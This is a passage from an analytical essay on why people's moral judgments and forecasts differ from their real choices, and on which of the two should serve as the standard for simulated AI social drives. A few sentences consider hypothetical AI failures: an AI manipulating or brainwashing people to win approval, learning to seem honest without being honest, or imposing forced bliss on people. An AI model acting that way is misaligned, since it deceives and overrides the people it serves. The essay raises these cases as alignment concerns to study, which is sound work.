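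The meals case shows another weakness in the explanation. "Save the five" and "don't take food from a child" are both familiar rules, so the explanation only makes a prediction if researchers can establish which one readers noticed most. If they infer this from the answers, no answer could count against the explanation.

### Answers that cost nothing

A third possibility is that people know roughly what they would do but say something more flattering. Someone answering a survey gives the answer they think will look best, because an inaccurate answer has no consequences for them. They would have to give something up to make the same impression only if the choice were real.

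*The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports, from seven studies, that participants correctly anticipated how their answers to moral dilemmas would affect others' views of their warmth and competence. When the situation favored one of these traits, participants shifted their public answers to display it. Refusing to do harm generally makes someone look warm, while sacrificing one person to save several makes them look competent. The more flattering answer therefore depends on the audience, so a researcher would need to know whom the participants wanted to impress.

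Participants did not shift their private answers in this way. Many surveys are anonymous, including the one by Tassy and colleagues, who also urged students to be as honest as possible. Real choices often have an audience, and Dong and colleagues note that people behave more morally when others are watching. An experimenter was in the room when students faced the mice, so they may have tried harder to look moral there than on the questionnaire.

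People may also want to look good to themselves, and anonymity does not remove that motive. But reputation still seems to matter. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues found in *Being good to look good* that among people who wanted a good reputation, those who claimed a strong moral character tended to judge others more harshly than themselves.

Wanting to look good to others or to oneself can't explain the cheating forecasts, because few people would exaggerate their own dishonesty for that reason.

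### Separate processes for judging and choosing

Tassy and colleagues suggest that people use partly different mental processes to answer "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?" When judging an act, they view it from outside and apply general norms, but when choosing, they imagine being in the situation and facing the consequences personally. If so, a fact about the situation could affect one answer more than the other.

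In one study of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, each step from a close relative toward a stranger as the person sacrificed multiplied the odds of approving the sacrifice by 1.17, and the odds of saying "I would" by 1.49. Each step up in the number of people saved multiplied the odds of both answers by 1.19. (The paper's abstract contradicts its results section by saying that this number had no effect.) The researchers also cite their earlier finding that disrupting a region at the front of the brain with magnetic pulses changed people's judgments but not their choices. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

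All these choices were imaginary, so they are forecasts. They show that forecasts differ from judgments, whereas the findings about mice, meals, money and cheating show how forecasts differ from real choices. Colman and colleagues also point out that judging and choosing can differ without being separate processes, because people may consider more than permissibility when they choose.

In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues had 14 people do the Pain versus Gain task in a brain scanner, once with real choices and once with imagined ones. Both versions had the same rounds, timing and sliding scale, but in the imagined version participants saw a blue screen instead of the video and pictured the result.

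On average, participants kept £15.77 in the real task and £14.45 in the imagined one (*p* = .025). The £1.32 difference, with a margin of error of about £1.10, is much smaller than the £11 gap between the Deciders and the people who read a short description, although these were different groups of people. Like the near-real version of the task, this result supports the explanation based on thin descriptions more than the one based on two processes.

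In the scans, real and imagined choices both activated areas that researchers associate with empathy and with thinking about other people's minds, including the insula and part of the temporoparietal junction. Imagined choices produced more activity in areas that people use to picture future events, such as the hippocampus. Real choices produced more activity in the amygdala, which responds to emotional and important events, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which FeldmanHall and colleagues link to emotional and social processing.

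Participants rated the real and imagined choices as equally distressing (*p* = .89), which counts against the idea that only real choices are emotional, and against the simplest version of the empathy gap. The researchers therefore suggest that the amygdala may have been responding to how much the real choice mattered, not how unpleasant it was. However, participants gave these ratings after seeing or picturing each result, so they may have felt differently while deciding.

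Different brain activity doesn't prove that people reason differently. Some difference is inevitable when one task requires imagination and the other doesn't, even if people weigh the money and the pain in the same way. The study also had only 14 participants after the researchers excluded four who doubted the set-up, so it could have missed smaller differences or exaggerated those it found.

### Reasons that a verdict leaves out

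A person can think an act permissible, or even admirable, and still have reasons not to do it. Three such reasons have come up in experiments or philosophical discussion.

- **Fairness over time.** Some participants in the shock experiment chose differently in the second round to spread the pain. A verdict on a single choice says nothing about who suffered last time.
- **Avoiding responsibility.** As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, people think that directly causing harm is worse than allowing it, and tend to see those who act as more blameworthy. In the usual sacrificial dilemma, the consequentialist option also requires action, so reluctance to be the one responsible looks the same as respect for a rule.
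- **Cost to oneself.** *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that ordinary morality often lets people refuse to make great sacrifices, even for a larger benefit to others. Someone who thinks it would be good to give a stranger a kidney, and keeps both of hers, need not be a hypocrite.

These reasons should produce different errors. Reluctance to take responsibility leads people to do nothing, while the prospect of personal loss makes them less generous. A concern for fairness can push someone either way, depending on who has already suffered, but it can affect a choice only if something relevant happened before it.

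Reasons like these easily explain why people don't do what they call right. It is less clear why the same reasons would make people's forecasts wrong, since someone who dislikes responsibility could allow for that in her forecast. The reasons explain the four findings only if people overlook them until they have to choose. People may overlook responsibility because it is hard to feel when nothing depends on the answer. That would also fit the accurate forecasts in the mind game, where cheating requires no separate act.

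### Weakness of will

The oldest explanation is that people sincerely judge one act to be best and then do another, which philosophers call weakness of will, or *akrasia*. Socrates denied that anyone knowingly chooses the worse option, but Aristotle replied in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people plainly seem to. He thought that weak-willed people have the right principle but that appetite or anger keeps them from using it, much as a drunk man can recite verses without understanding them. Some deliberate and then fail to stick to their conclusion, while others are too impetuous to deliberate. Aristotle distinguished both from self-indulgent people, who pursue pleasure because they think they should.

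The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out the puzzle more exactly in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" If people who are free to choose do what they most want, and they most want what they judge best, then it seems that nobody could freely do what they judge worse. Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgments. A diner may conclude that, all things considered, her reasons favor returning the extra change. When she pockets the money, she has also judged, without conditions, that keeping it is better. She is being irrational, but she has not contradicted herself, because the first judgment was only about what her reasons support.

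Davidson later proposed that the mind has partly independent divisions, so that one can settle on an action while another prompts a different one. Tassy and colleagues think their results fit this picture. But if the students sincerely judged a sacrifice unacceptable and expected to make it anyway, many of them were predicting their own weakness. Weakness of will makes people act worse than they judge they should, but it makes their forecasts wrong only if they are unaware of it.

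Philosophers also disagree about whether a sincere moral judgment has to motivate the person who makes it. Internalists hold that it must provide some motivation, which stronger desires can outweigh. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to do what is right, which a person could lack. Their usual example is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. Internalists often reply that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong.

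If someone says that keeping extra change is wrong but isn't tempted to return it, an internalist would conclude that she didn't mean what she said, while an externalist would allow that she may have meant it and not cared. Surveys can't settle this, because they don't record how reluctant people were to do what they called wrong. Most internalists would also deny that an artificial agent was making moral judgments if it labeled acts right or wrong but had no drive connected to the labels.

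*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* takes the more radical position that judgment and action are a unity. It discusses an experiment by McNamee in which 57% of participants did not help a distressed victim, though 72% said afterwards that helping was the right thing for them to do. Even if everyone who helped thought it was right, at least 29% of participants endorsed helping but didn't help. The paper interprets those who didn't help as having judged at that moment that not helping was right, whereas the usual interpretation is that the people who endorsed helping but didn't help failed to act on their judgment.

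This may be true of some of them, since people can change their minds once the pressure is off. But if we infer people's judgments only from their conduct, nobody can act against their judgment, and no experiment could show otherwise. The theory needs independent evidence of what people thought at the time.

People who break a rule they have endorsed may have endorsed it only for others. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* cites philosophers who attribute hypocrisy to a double standard, strict for others and lax for oneself. Someone with such a standard might feel no conflict when breaking the rule.

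### Six explanations and four findings

The table below compares the explanations with the four findings. "Yes" means the explanation predicts an error in the observed direction, and "no" means it predicts the opposite error. The empathy gap has two rows because people could either overestimate or underestimate their distress. Fairness over time has no row because it makes no clear prediction for any finding.

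| Explanation | Mice: more pressed than said so | Meals: fewer switched than said so | Money: people kept more than said so | Test: people cheated less than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy gap: people underestimate their distress at doing wrong | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empathy gap: people overestimate that distress | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Thin description: a rule against harm or cheating wins | Yes | No | Yes | No |
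| Self-presentation: people give the kindest-looking answer | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Separate processes, if forecasts resemble judgments | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Avoiding responsibility | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Cost to oneself | No prediction | No prediction | Yes | No |
| Weakness of will | No prediction | Unclear | Yes | No |

No explanation in the table accounts for all four findings. In the studies of mice and money, people were more willing to inflict harm than they had predicted. In the studies of meals and cheating, they were more reluctant to do something questionable. The view that people are more ruthless than they think and the view that they are more scrupulous can therefore each account for only half of the findings.

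The two versions of the empathy gap could explain all the results if researchers could choose between them for each experiment, but then the theory would predict nothing. Self-presentation could also explain the results with meals if people thought that saving the five looked best, but it still could not explain the cheating. Combining reluctance to take responsibility with cost to oneself would explain the results for meals, money and cheating, but it would predict the wrong result for the mice.

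Some of the differences may also come from features of the experiments, such as the students' doubts about the shocks or the time limit for the meals. The cheating finding is the least open to such objections because it has replicated, and most of the explanations don't fit it.

To choose between explanations, researchers would have to change one supposed cause at a time, as Teper and colleagues did with arousal. They could give the same false signals to people forecasting what they would do with the mice and the meals. If misjudged arousal is responsible, people who believe they are aroused should be more likely to say they would press the button and less likely to say they would switch the meals. If neither forecast changes, the empathy gap would be a poor explanation for these two findings, even if it explains cheating well.

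## Should judgments or behavior be the standard?

No single theory explains why people's moral judgments and behavior differ, so nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other. Anyone who checks a simulated social drive against human data has to choose between them based on the purpose of the check.

### Accuracy and desirability

Researchers use the word "validation" both for checking whether an artificial drive works like the human one and for checking whether an AI should act as that drive would make it act.

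The right standard can depend on whether the goal is to model people or to build a safe agent. In the circuit that Byrnes proposes, an enemy's pain is rewarding. If that is true of people, then an agent that enjoys its enemies' pain is an accurate model, but few people would want it to run a hospital. An engineer could remove the spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", which would make the agent less like a person but probably safer.

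Scientists can hope to settle by observation whether a standard accurately describes human beings. Human data can also inform the question of whether that standard is desirable, but cannot answer it, because that question is about what ought to happen.

Engineers need an accurate model of a human drive even if they don't intend to copy it exactly. To remove spite without damaging compassion, they have to know how the two work together, and if their model of spite is wrong, they will mispredict the effects of removing it.

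### The argument for behavior

The case for using behavior as the standard has three premises.

1. A social drive matters because of what it makes an agent do.
2. The standard for a drive should therefore be a sample of what people do, or something that predicts it.
3. Moral verdicts are not samples of conduct, and they predict it badly.

This argument is strong if the goal is accuracy. A model of hunger that matched what people say about food rather than what they eat would be a poor one. But all three of the argument's premises are open to objection.

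Social drives make people praise, blame and punish each other as well as help and harm each other. Praise, blame and punishment depend on what people think of an act, not only on whether they would do it themselves. Bialek made a similar point in defense of trolley problems. A diner who would keep extra change may still think less of a friend who does. A simulated diner that returned the money as often as people do, but never minded when others kept it, would be missing part of the drive.

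Other people's judgments can also affect behavior directly. Byrnes thinks that people have an innate drive for approval, which leads them to follow norms, enforce them and avoid blame. Suppose a simulated diner who gets too much change feels nothing for the waiter but wants the waiter's good opinion. Whether it returns the money will depend on what waiters disapprove of, so a modeler who knew only what waiters do when they get too much change themselves could easily predict the wrong result.

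The claim that moral judgments predict behavior poorly was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, because the shock experiment and Dickinson's bonus task have both shown a weak positive link between the two.

The remaining premise is that the standard should be a sample of conduct, but such a sample includes people's lapses. All 20 Deciders in the Pain versus Gain task kept some money at a stranger's expense. They held themselves most responsible for the shocks, rating their own responsibility at 6.35 out of 8, higher than the experimenter's or the Receiver's. An AI assistant that let a stranger suffer for £12 would match their behavior well, but hardly anyone would want such an assistant.

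FeldmanHall and colleagues quote Bertrand Russell's remark that people have one morality "which we preach but do not practice" and another that they practice but seldom preach. A model of human beings needs to include both moralities, but the fact that people do something is not a reason for a machine to do it.

### Many motives for the same conduct

Even if accuracy is the only goal, conduct has a limitation that collecting more of it cannot remove.

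In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out what reward the person is pursuing. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to infer two things at once: the reward function, which is what the person wants, and what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the planner. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all of the person's biases and errors. In symbols,

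planner(reward) = conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward is.

For example, a woman with a spare meal might give it to her hungry neighbor when she can see him and eat it herself when she can't. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

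| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful friend | Giving is worth 2 and eating is worth 1, wherever he is | Picks the best option, but overlooks people she can't see |
| Squeamish neighbor | Giving is worth 2 if she can see him and 0 if she can't; eating is worth 1 | Picks the best option without error |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Gives when he is in sight and eats when he isn't |
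| Bungling enemy | Giving is worth −2 and eating is worth −1, wherever he is | Overlooks people she can't see, and picks the worst option by her own standards |

The four accounts predict the same conduct but have very different implications for engineers. If she is a forgetful friend, engineers should copy her compassion and correct her forgetfulness. If she is squeamish, her drive is an aversion to the sight of hunger, and a clever AI with that drive might arrange never to see anyone hungry.

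An experimenter could remind her about the neighbor. If she then gives him the meal, she looks like a forgetful friend. But she might instead be a squeamish neighbor who dislikes thinking about hunger as much as seeing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

An AI that acts on her behalf also has no safe choice. Regret is how much worse an agent does, according to some reward function, than it could have done. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her conduct gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

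Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't help us reject the bungling enemy theory. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. "She wants nothing and does what she does" takes hardly any code beyond a description of her conduct, so its program is among the shortest. The bungling enemy explanation is the forgetful friend explanation with the signs reversed in two places, so their programs are about equally long.

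They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can affect how much that person will pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and program length depends on the programming language, but the reversed explanation is a problem however long the reasonable one is.

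People nevertheless interpret each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as a sensible choice, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

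Anyone who writes a candidate specification has to make assumptions of this kind. The formula is a guess about the reward, and the learning program is a guess about the planner. Even if the simulated agent behaves as people do, many other pairs of guesses would have produced the same behavior. Byrnes wants a specification to fit neuroscience as well as behavior. This should help, because evidence about the brain can count against explanations that fit the behavior. A circuit in the hypothalamus that responded to a friend's hunger would be evidence against the creature-of-habit explanation.

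People's statements can help too. If the woman says, "I forgot he was there, and I feel awful," she sounds like the forgetful friend. But speaking is also behavior, and a squeamish neighbor who wanted to look kind might say the same thing. Her words count as evidence only if we assume that people are usually honest about what they want. That assumption is reasonable, and it makes judgments worth collecting even when the only aim is an accurate model.

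### The argument for judgments

The case for judgments has two premises.

1. An AI should act in ways that people endorse.
2. Moral verdicts express what people endorse.

Moral judgments have an advantage as a standard because they at least concern which behavior is desirable. A survey can record people's view that keeping extra change is wrong, whereas a count of diners who return it only measures what they do. The judgments might still be mistaken, since large majorities have approved of things that later generations found appalling. Hume's argument applies to judgments as well as behavior, because both what most people call right and what most people do are facts about people.

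People's moral judgments also depend on how the question is asked, as Bigman and Gray found when they added the option of equal treatment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

People's quick answers may also differ from their considered ones. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles, then gave them arguments that one choice was the rational one. Some participants changed their minds. If an AI should act as people endorse, it isn't clear whether it should follow their answers from before or after they heard the arguments.

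The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people should adjust their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two agree, which he called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that all such proposals to date are underdefined and disputed. A more modest approach would be to give people the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, then ask them again a few weeks later. Verdicts that people still held would be better evidence of what they endorse than a click on a website.

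It would matter who presented the arguments. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. If a system is judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, one that respects their preferences can't be distinguished from one that has changed them. Moral judgments raise the same problem, because an AI that helped people reflect on its own conduct could end up with their approval whatever it did.

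Another objection to inferring innate drives from verdicts is that a verdict may express a learned norm. In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes says only that innate reactions contribute to moral intuitions, which leaves plenty of room for upbringing. He thinks that people often adopt the values of those they admire. For instance, someone whose friends all love wine may become a proud connoisseur because it is pleasant to imagine the friends' approval. A diner could similarly learn that keeping extra change is wrong without feeling anything for the waiter. Her verdict would then be evidence of a drive for approval, not of compassion.

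But behavior is learned too. A diner who returns the money has learned what money is, what waiters earn and how people in her town treat those who keep it. So to compare a specification of the drives with human judgments or behavior, a modeler has to give the simulated agent something like a human upbringing and see what the drives and upbringing produce together.

Differences between cultures could make this a demanding test. Byrnes believes that the innate circuits are essentially the same in everyone, though some drives may be stronger in some people. If he is right, a single specification should be able to reproduce both the British and the Chinese choices about the children's meals, with the difference coming mostly from what the agents experienced while growing up.

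### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists have long argued over a similar question, whether to rely on people's stated preferences (what they say they want) or their revealed preferences (what their choices imply). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. Part of the idea's appeal was that explaining behavior only in terms of behavior seemed more scientific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed him.

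The economist Amartya Sen was an early critic of inferring preferences from choices alone, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and in later work. In one of his examples, which comes up in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a polite guest leaves the last apple in a bowl for someone else, but would have taken one if there had been two. Going by his choices, he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, which looks inconsistent. His choices make sense once we know that he likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one.

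Sen also argued that consistent choices don't prove good sense, as Martins (2007) explains in *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*. Someone who always picked the thing he hated most would be perfectly consistent. This is the same problem as the bungling enemy, and it suggests that Sen had informally noticed what Armstrong and Mindermann later proved.

Sen separates two reasons for acting against one's narrow interests. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes us feel worse, so helping improves our own welfare. In commitment, people follow a rule or a moral demand even though it leaves them worse off. Byrnes's proposed compassion circuit is a good model of sympathy, but it could not make an agent keep a promise to somebody whose feelings the agent never considers. Checking that the agent helps as often as people do would not show whether it acts from sympathy or commitment.

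In a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complains that economists expect one ranking of options to represent a person's interests and welfare, their idea of what should be done, and their actual choices. He writes that anyone who sees no difference between these must be "a bit of a fool". Using a single set of reference data to measure both the accuracy and the desirability of artificial social drives would repeat the mistake.

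The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) also rejects the view that preferences are just the ranking implicit in choices. A common argument against this view is that a choice reveals what someone wants only if we know what they believed. For example, many of the students at the mouse cages doubted that the shocks were real, so a student who pressed the button may have preferred one shocked mouse to five, or may have thought it was probably a trick and not wanted to risk looking indifferent.

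Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, have taken up the same dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers whether an AI should follow the preferences that a person's behavior reveals. The data are easy to obtain, and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But behavior is reliable evidence only of what people prefer in situations they encounter, and it can reflect entrenched discrimination. Gabriel also sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI ought to do.

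*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that people have adjusted to poor options, as when someone who has never been able to afford a holiday says she doesn't want one.

This last problem also affects stated preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize using preferences as the target and argue that an AI should instead meet normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. On this view, the verdicts in most moral psychology concern the wrong kind of agent. People may accept or even admire a mother who puts her own child before five strangers, but they could still object to a hospital scheduling system that favored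 its designer's children.

However, people's past choices do seem to predict their future choices slightly better than their words do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices from their earlier ones, and another predicted them from the written instructions. The participants' bonuses could depend on the results.

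The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that read the instructions was right 71% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but is less than half a question out of 13. Just two past choices were as useful as a participant's instructions. The instructions were less useful mostly because people wrote them poorly. When an AI wrote instructions after facing the same task, another AI that followed them did about as well as the one that saw the choices.

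Participants varied widely around these averages. Choices were the better guide for about half of them and instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. Participants could also decide which of the two agents would act for them, and they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance. We therefore shouldn't assume that people know whether their words or their actions represent them better.

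These were choices about money, which may be easier to predict than moral ones. The scoring also assumes that a participant's own later choice is always the right answer. Some of the questions tested for a pattern in which many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of options is the first with every probability divided by four, which should not change people's preference according to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

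An AI that copied this pattern would be an accurate stand-in, but whether it would be a good one depends on whether the pattern is a mistake, and people disagree about that. Some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds about puzzles of the same kind. We can't tell from the choices alone whether to copy the pattern or correct it.

### Which human tendencies to copy

Byrnes wants engineers to edit human social instincts, not copy them wholesale, and would leave out bloodlust and status-seeking, for example.

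Byrnes distinguishes four main forces in human social life. Sympathy makes a friend's pain unpleasant and a friend's pleasure enjoyable, and the drive for approval makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of us. Schadenfreude and the satisfaction of provoking someone we dislike are the counterparts for enemies. Byrnes thinks that an AGI should have sympathy and the drive for approval but does not need the other two. For example, it would not need spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough.

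Removing spite might be difficult because the circuit relies on an agent's own feelings to read other people's, so an agent that lacked a major emotion might misread people who have it. He suggests that engineers may have to keep spite at a very low level, include it only during training, or find a substitute that no animal uses.

Byrnes does not think that sympathy would be safe on its own. A powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce pain might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. He argues that in people, the drive for approval works against this, because it leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and attachment to social norms. But a drive for approval is also dangerous, because an AI that wanted admiration could get it by brainwashing people, and it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He would prefer an AI whose pride in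 honesty grew out of a dislike of being confused, as he thinks his own did. He does not know how strong each drive should be.

Another question is whose welfare should count. An AI might care too little about people, or waste resources on the happiness of teddy bears. Byrnes says his gut feeling is to make it care about people in particular and let animals benefit from people's concern for them. Many people would disagree.

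Behavior plays little part in these choices. Byrnes rejects the heroin-drip future because he doesn't want it, and he expects the vast majority of people to agree. He is appealing to what people endorse, and a survey could test whether he is right about them. He says his latest ideas need much more scrutiny.

Human behavior does help Byrnes with a different problem, predicting what a given mixture of drives would lead to. Ordinary people don't force others into a life of artificial bliss, which is some evidence that sympathy and the drive for approval can balance each other at the strengths they have in humans. The evidence is weaker for an AI with far more power than any human. Byrnes worries that people may behave well partly because they could get caught, and that the same drives would restrain an AI much less if it could never be caught.

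Experiments in which people think nobody will find out are therefore especially relevant. Their results are only partly reassuring, since Teper's students cheated little but most of Batson's participants who lost the coin flip ignored the result.

### Which data answer which question

Accuracy itself divides into several questions, and they call for different evidence.

| Question | Most useful human data | What the data leave open |
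|---|---|---|
| Does the agent act as people act? | Real-stakes choices | Which drives and errors produced the choices |
| Does it praise, blame and punish as people do? | Moral judgments, and records of whom people reward or punish | Whether the norms are innate or learned |
| Does its drive work like the human one? | Choices and judgments in varied circumstances, with evidence from the brain | What counts as a drive and what counts as an error |
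| Should an AI act this way? | Considered judgments about an AI in that role | Whether the judgments are right |

Detailed forecasts, like those in the near-real version of the Pain versus Gain task, might stand in for real-stakes choices that would be unethical or too expensive to stage.

When people's moral judgments and behavior conflict, the standard should depend on the agent's purpose. A simulated diner that returned extra change as often as the customers in Brno would be an accurate model of them, but if the same program worked as a cashier, people would expect it to return the money every time.

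## Testing a simulated agent on both what it would choose and what it does

Students who faced the mouse cages pressed the button more often than students who only imagined the cages predicted they would. To model the drives behind that choice accurately, a designer can test whether a simulated agent reproduces both figures. The real choices are easy to compare, because the designer can present the agent with simulated cages and count how often it presses. The forecasts are harder to compare, because an agent without language cannot answer a questionnaire.

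### Asking a question without words

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning use a learned network to estimate the value of each available action, meaning how much reward will follow it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training raises the estimates for actions that bring more reward than expected and lowers them for actions that bring less.

To read these estimates without letting the agent act, the designer can feed the network the input that the cages would produce, record the estimates for pressing and for doing nothing, and stop the program. The agent receives no reward and learns nothing. If the estimate for pressing is higher, the designer counts the agent as one that would press. Repeating this with 1,000 agents that grew up in different simulated worlds gives a percentage to compare with the students' 66%.

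The result corresponds to a person's forecast of their own behavior, since it concerns what the agent itself would do. To get an equivalent of a moral judgment, the designer could show the agent another agent pressing the button and record whether watching is rewarding or unpleasant.

If the imagined cages and the simulated ones supply exactly the same input, the estimates will be the same too, and the gap will be zero except for chance. The specification therefore has to include something that differs between imagining and acting. In the compassion circuit that Byrnes proposes, the obvious candidate is bodily arousal. Suppose that

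chance of pressing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × *d*))

where *d* is the difference between the two estimates in a calm agent and *a* is arousal. With *d* = 0.66 and *a* = 1, the chance is 66% (the matching digits are a coincidence). If arousal is 2.5 times as high at the cages, the chance is 84%.

The formula now fits both human figures, but this was almost guaranteed because it has two adjustable numbers. The gap tests the formula only when something else fixes one of those numbers, such as heart rates measured in both groups of students or a second experiment.

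### Which agents pass the mouse test

The human figures are uncertain, so the designer needs a range for each. For a share *p* in a group of *n* people,

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

This gives a margin of 5.2 points for the 84% of 192 students who pressed and 10.2 points for the 66% of 83 who said they would. The margin for the 18-point gap is √(5.2² + 10.2²) = 11.4 points, which gives the range of about 7 to 29 points. It is easy to simulate 10,000 agents, which brings their margin below one point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human samples.

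An agent passes if it presses 79–89% of the time when it acts and 56–76% of the time when it imagines the cages, with a gap of 7–29 points between the two rates.

| Simulated agents | Press when they act | Would press when they imagine | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimates in both versions | 84% | 84% | 0 | Fail on the imagined share and the gap |
| Arousal 2.5 times as high at the cages | 84% | 66% | +18 | Pass |
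| Arousal 1.3 times as high at the cages | 80% | 74% | +6 | Pass on both shares, fail on the gap |
| Reluctant to press any button | 50% | 32% | +18 | Pass on the gap, fail on both shares |

The agents with slightly raised arousal press a little too seldom when they act and a little too often when they imagine acting. Each error is small enough to be due to chance, but the two add up in the gap between acting and imagining. The designer should not make too much of this near miss. Even a perfect specification would fail at least one of the three checks about one time in nine, because the students were only a sample.

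Halving the interval for the gap would take about 1,100 students if researchers quadrupled both groups, but only about 830 if they tested 360 at the cages and had 470 imagine them. The second plan needs fewer students because nearly 80% of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the imagined group in 2018. Sessions with live mice also cost more than online forms. If they cost ten times as much, the cheapest way to halve the interval would be to test about 220 students at the cages, hardly more than in 2018, and have 910 imagine them.

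### The meals as a held-out test

A held-out test uses data that was not used to set the agent's adjustable numbers. The study of meals for Ugandan children is a good choice because its gap is reversed, with fewer people switching than said they would. The designer can set *d* from the answers of participants who only imagined the choice, keep the arousal ratio of 2.5 from the mouse study, and predict how many people would actually switch.

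| Participants | Said they would switch | Predicted to switch | Did switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 91% | more than 99% | 80% |
| Chinese | 73% | 92% | 49% |

The shares who switched have margins of error of about 12 points, so both predictions fail. Uncertainty in the forecasts can't explain the failure, because multiplying *d* by more than 1 always moves the share further from 50%, while in the meal experiment the shares moved toward 50%.

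Gold and colleagues' 11-second limit might explain some of the failure. But if the arousal ratio were right, about 20% of the British participants and 47% of the Chinese would have had to run out of time. The designer can check this by giving the simulated agents the same limit.

A more promising fix would add another drive that grows stronger when the choice is real, such as a reluctance to take something from a particular child. The designer would then have used the meals to build the specification, so would need a third experiment to test it.

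### Two specifications that fit the same averages

Matching both the real and the imagined average does not show which specification is right either. At least two specifications can reproduce the averages from the Pain versus Gain task, where participants kept £12.52 for real and said they would keep £1.53 after reading the short description.

Suppose that in each of the 20 rounds an agent either keeps £1 or spends it to spare the Receiver a shock. Let *m* be how strongly the pound attracts the agent and *h* how strongly the Receiver's pain repels it. In the real task, under both specifications, the agent tends to keep the pound when

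*m* > *h*

The faint-money specification assumes that imagined money counts for less than imagined harm. An agent that imagines the task tends to keep the pound when

*w* × *m* > *h*, where *w* is less than 1

FeldmanHall and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. The approval specification assumes instead that the agent expects a kind answer to win approval, worth *s*. It tends to say it would keep the pound when

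*m* > *h* + *s*

We set *m* = 4, *h* = 3.5, *w* = 1/4 and *s* = 3, and convert the difference between the two sides into a probability as we did for the mice. Under both specifications, the agents keep 62% of the money (£12.45) in the real task and 8% (£1.52) when they imagine it.

The approval specification leaves *s* out of the real choice. This omission needs some defense, because people can win approval through their actions as well as their words. The researchers asked 15 of the Deciders how closely watched they had felt, and the answers were not significantly related to how much money they kept, but 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

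The near-real version is a problem for both specifications because its participants kept about as much imaginary money as the Deciders kept real money. The faint-money specification predicts that they would keep about £1.50, because the money was as imaginary as before, or even less if meeting the Receiver made the pain more vivid. The approval specification also predicts about £1.50 or less, because kindness still cost participants no money and there were now people in the building to impress.

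Both specifications can be kept if they are amended. In the faint-money specification, *w* could depend on detail instead of on whether the money is real, and rise toward 1 as the agent makes repeated choices and sees its balance change. In the approval specification, *s* could apply only when the agent describes itself in answer to a question, and vanish when it makes a series of choices on a screen.

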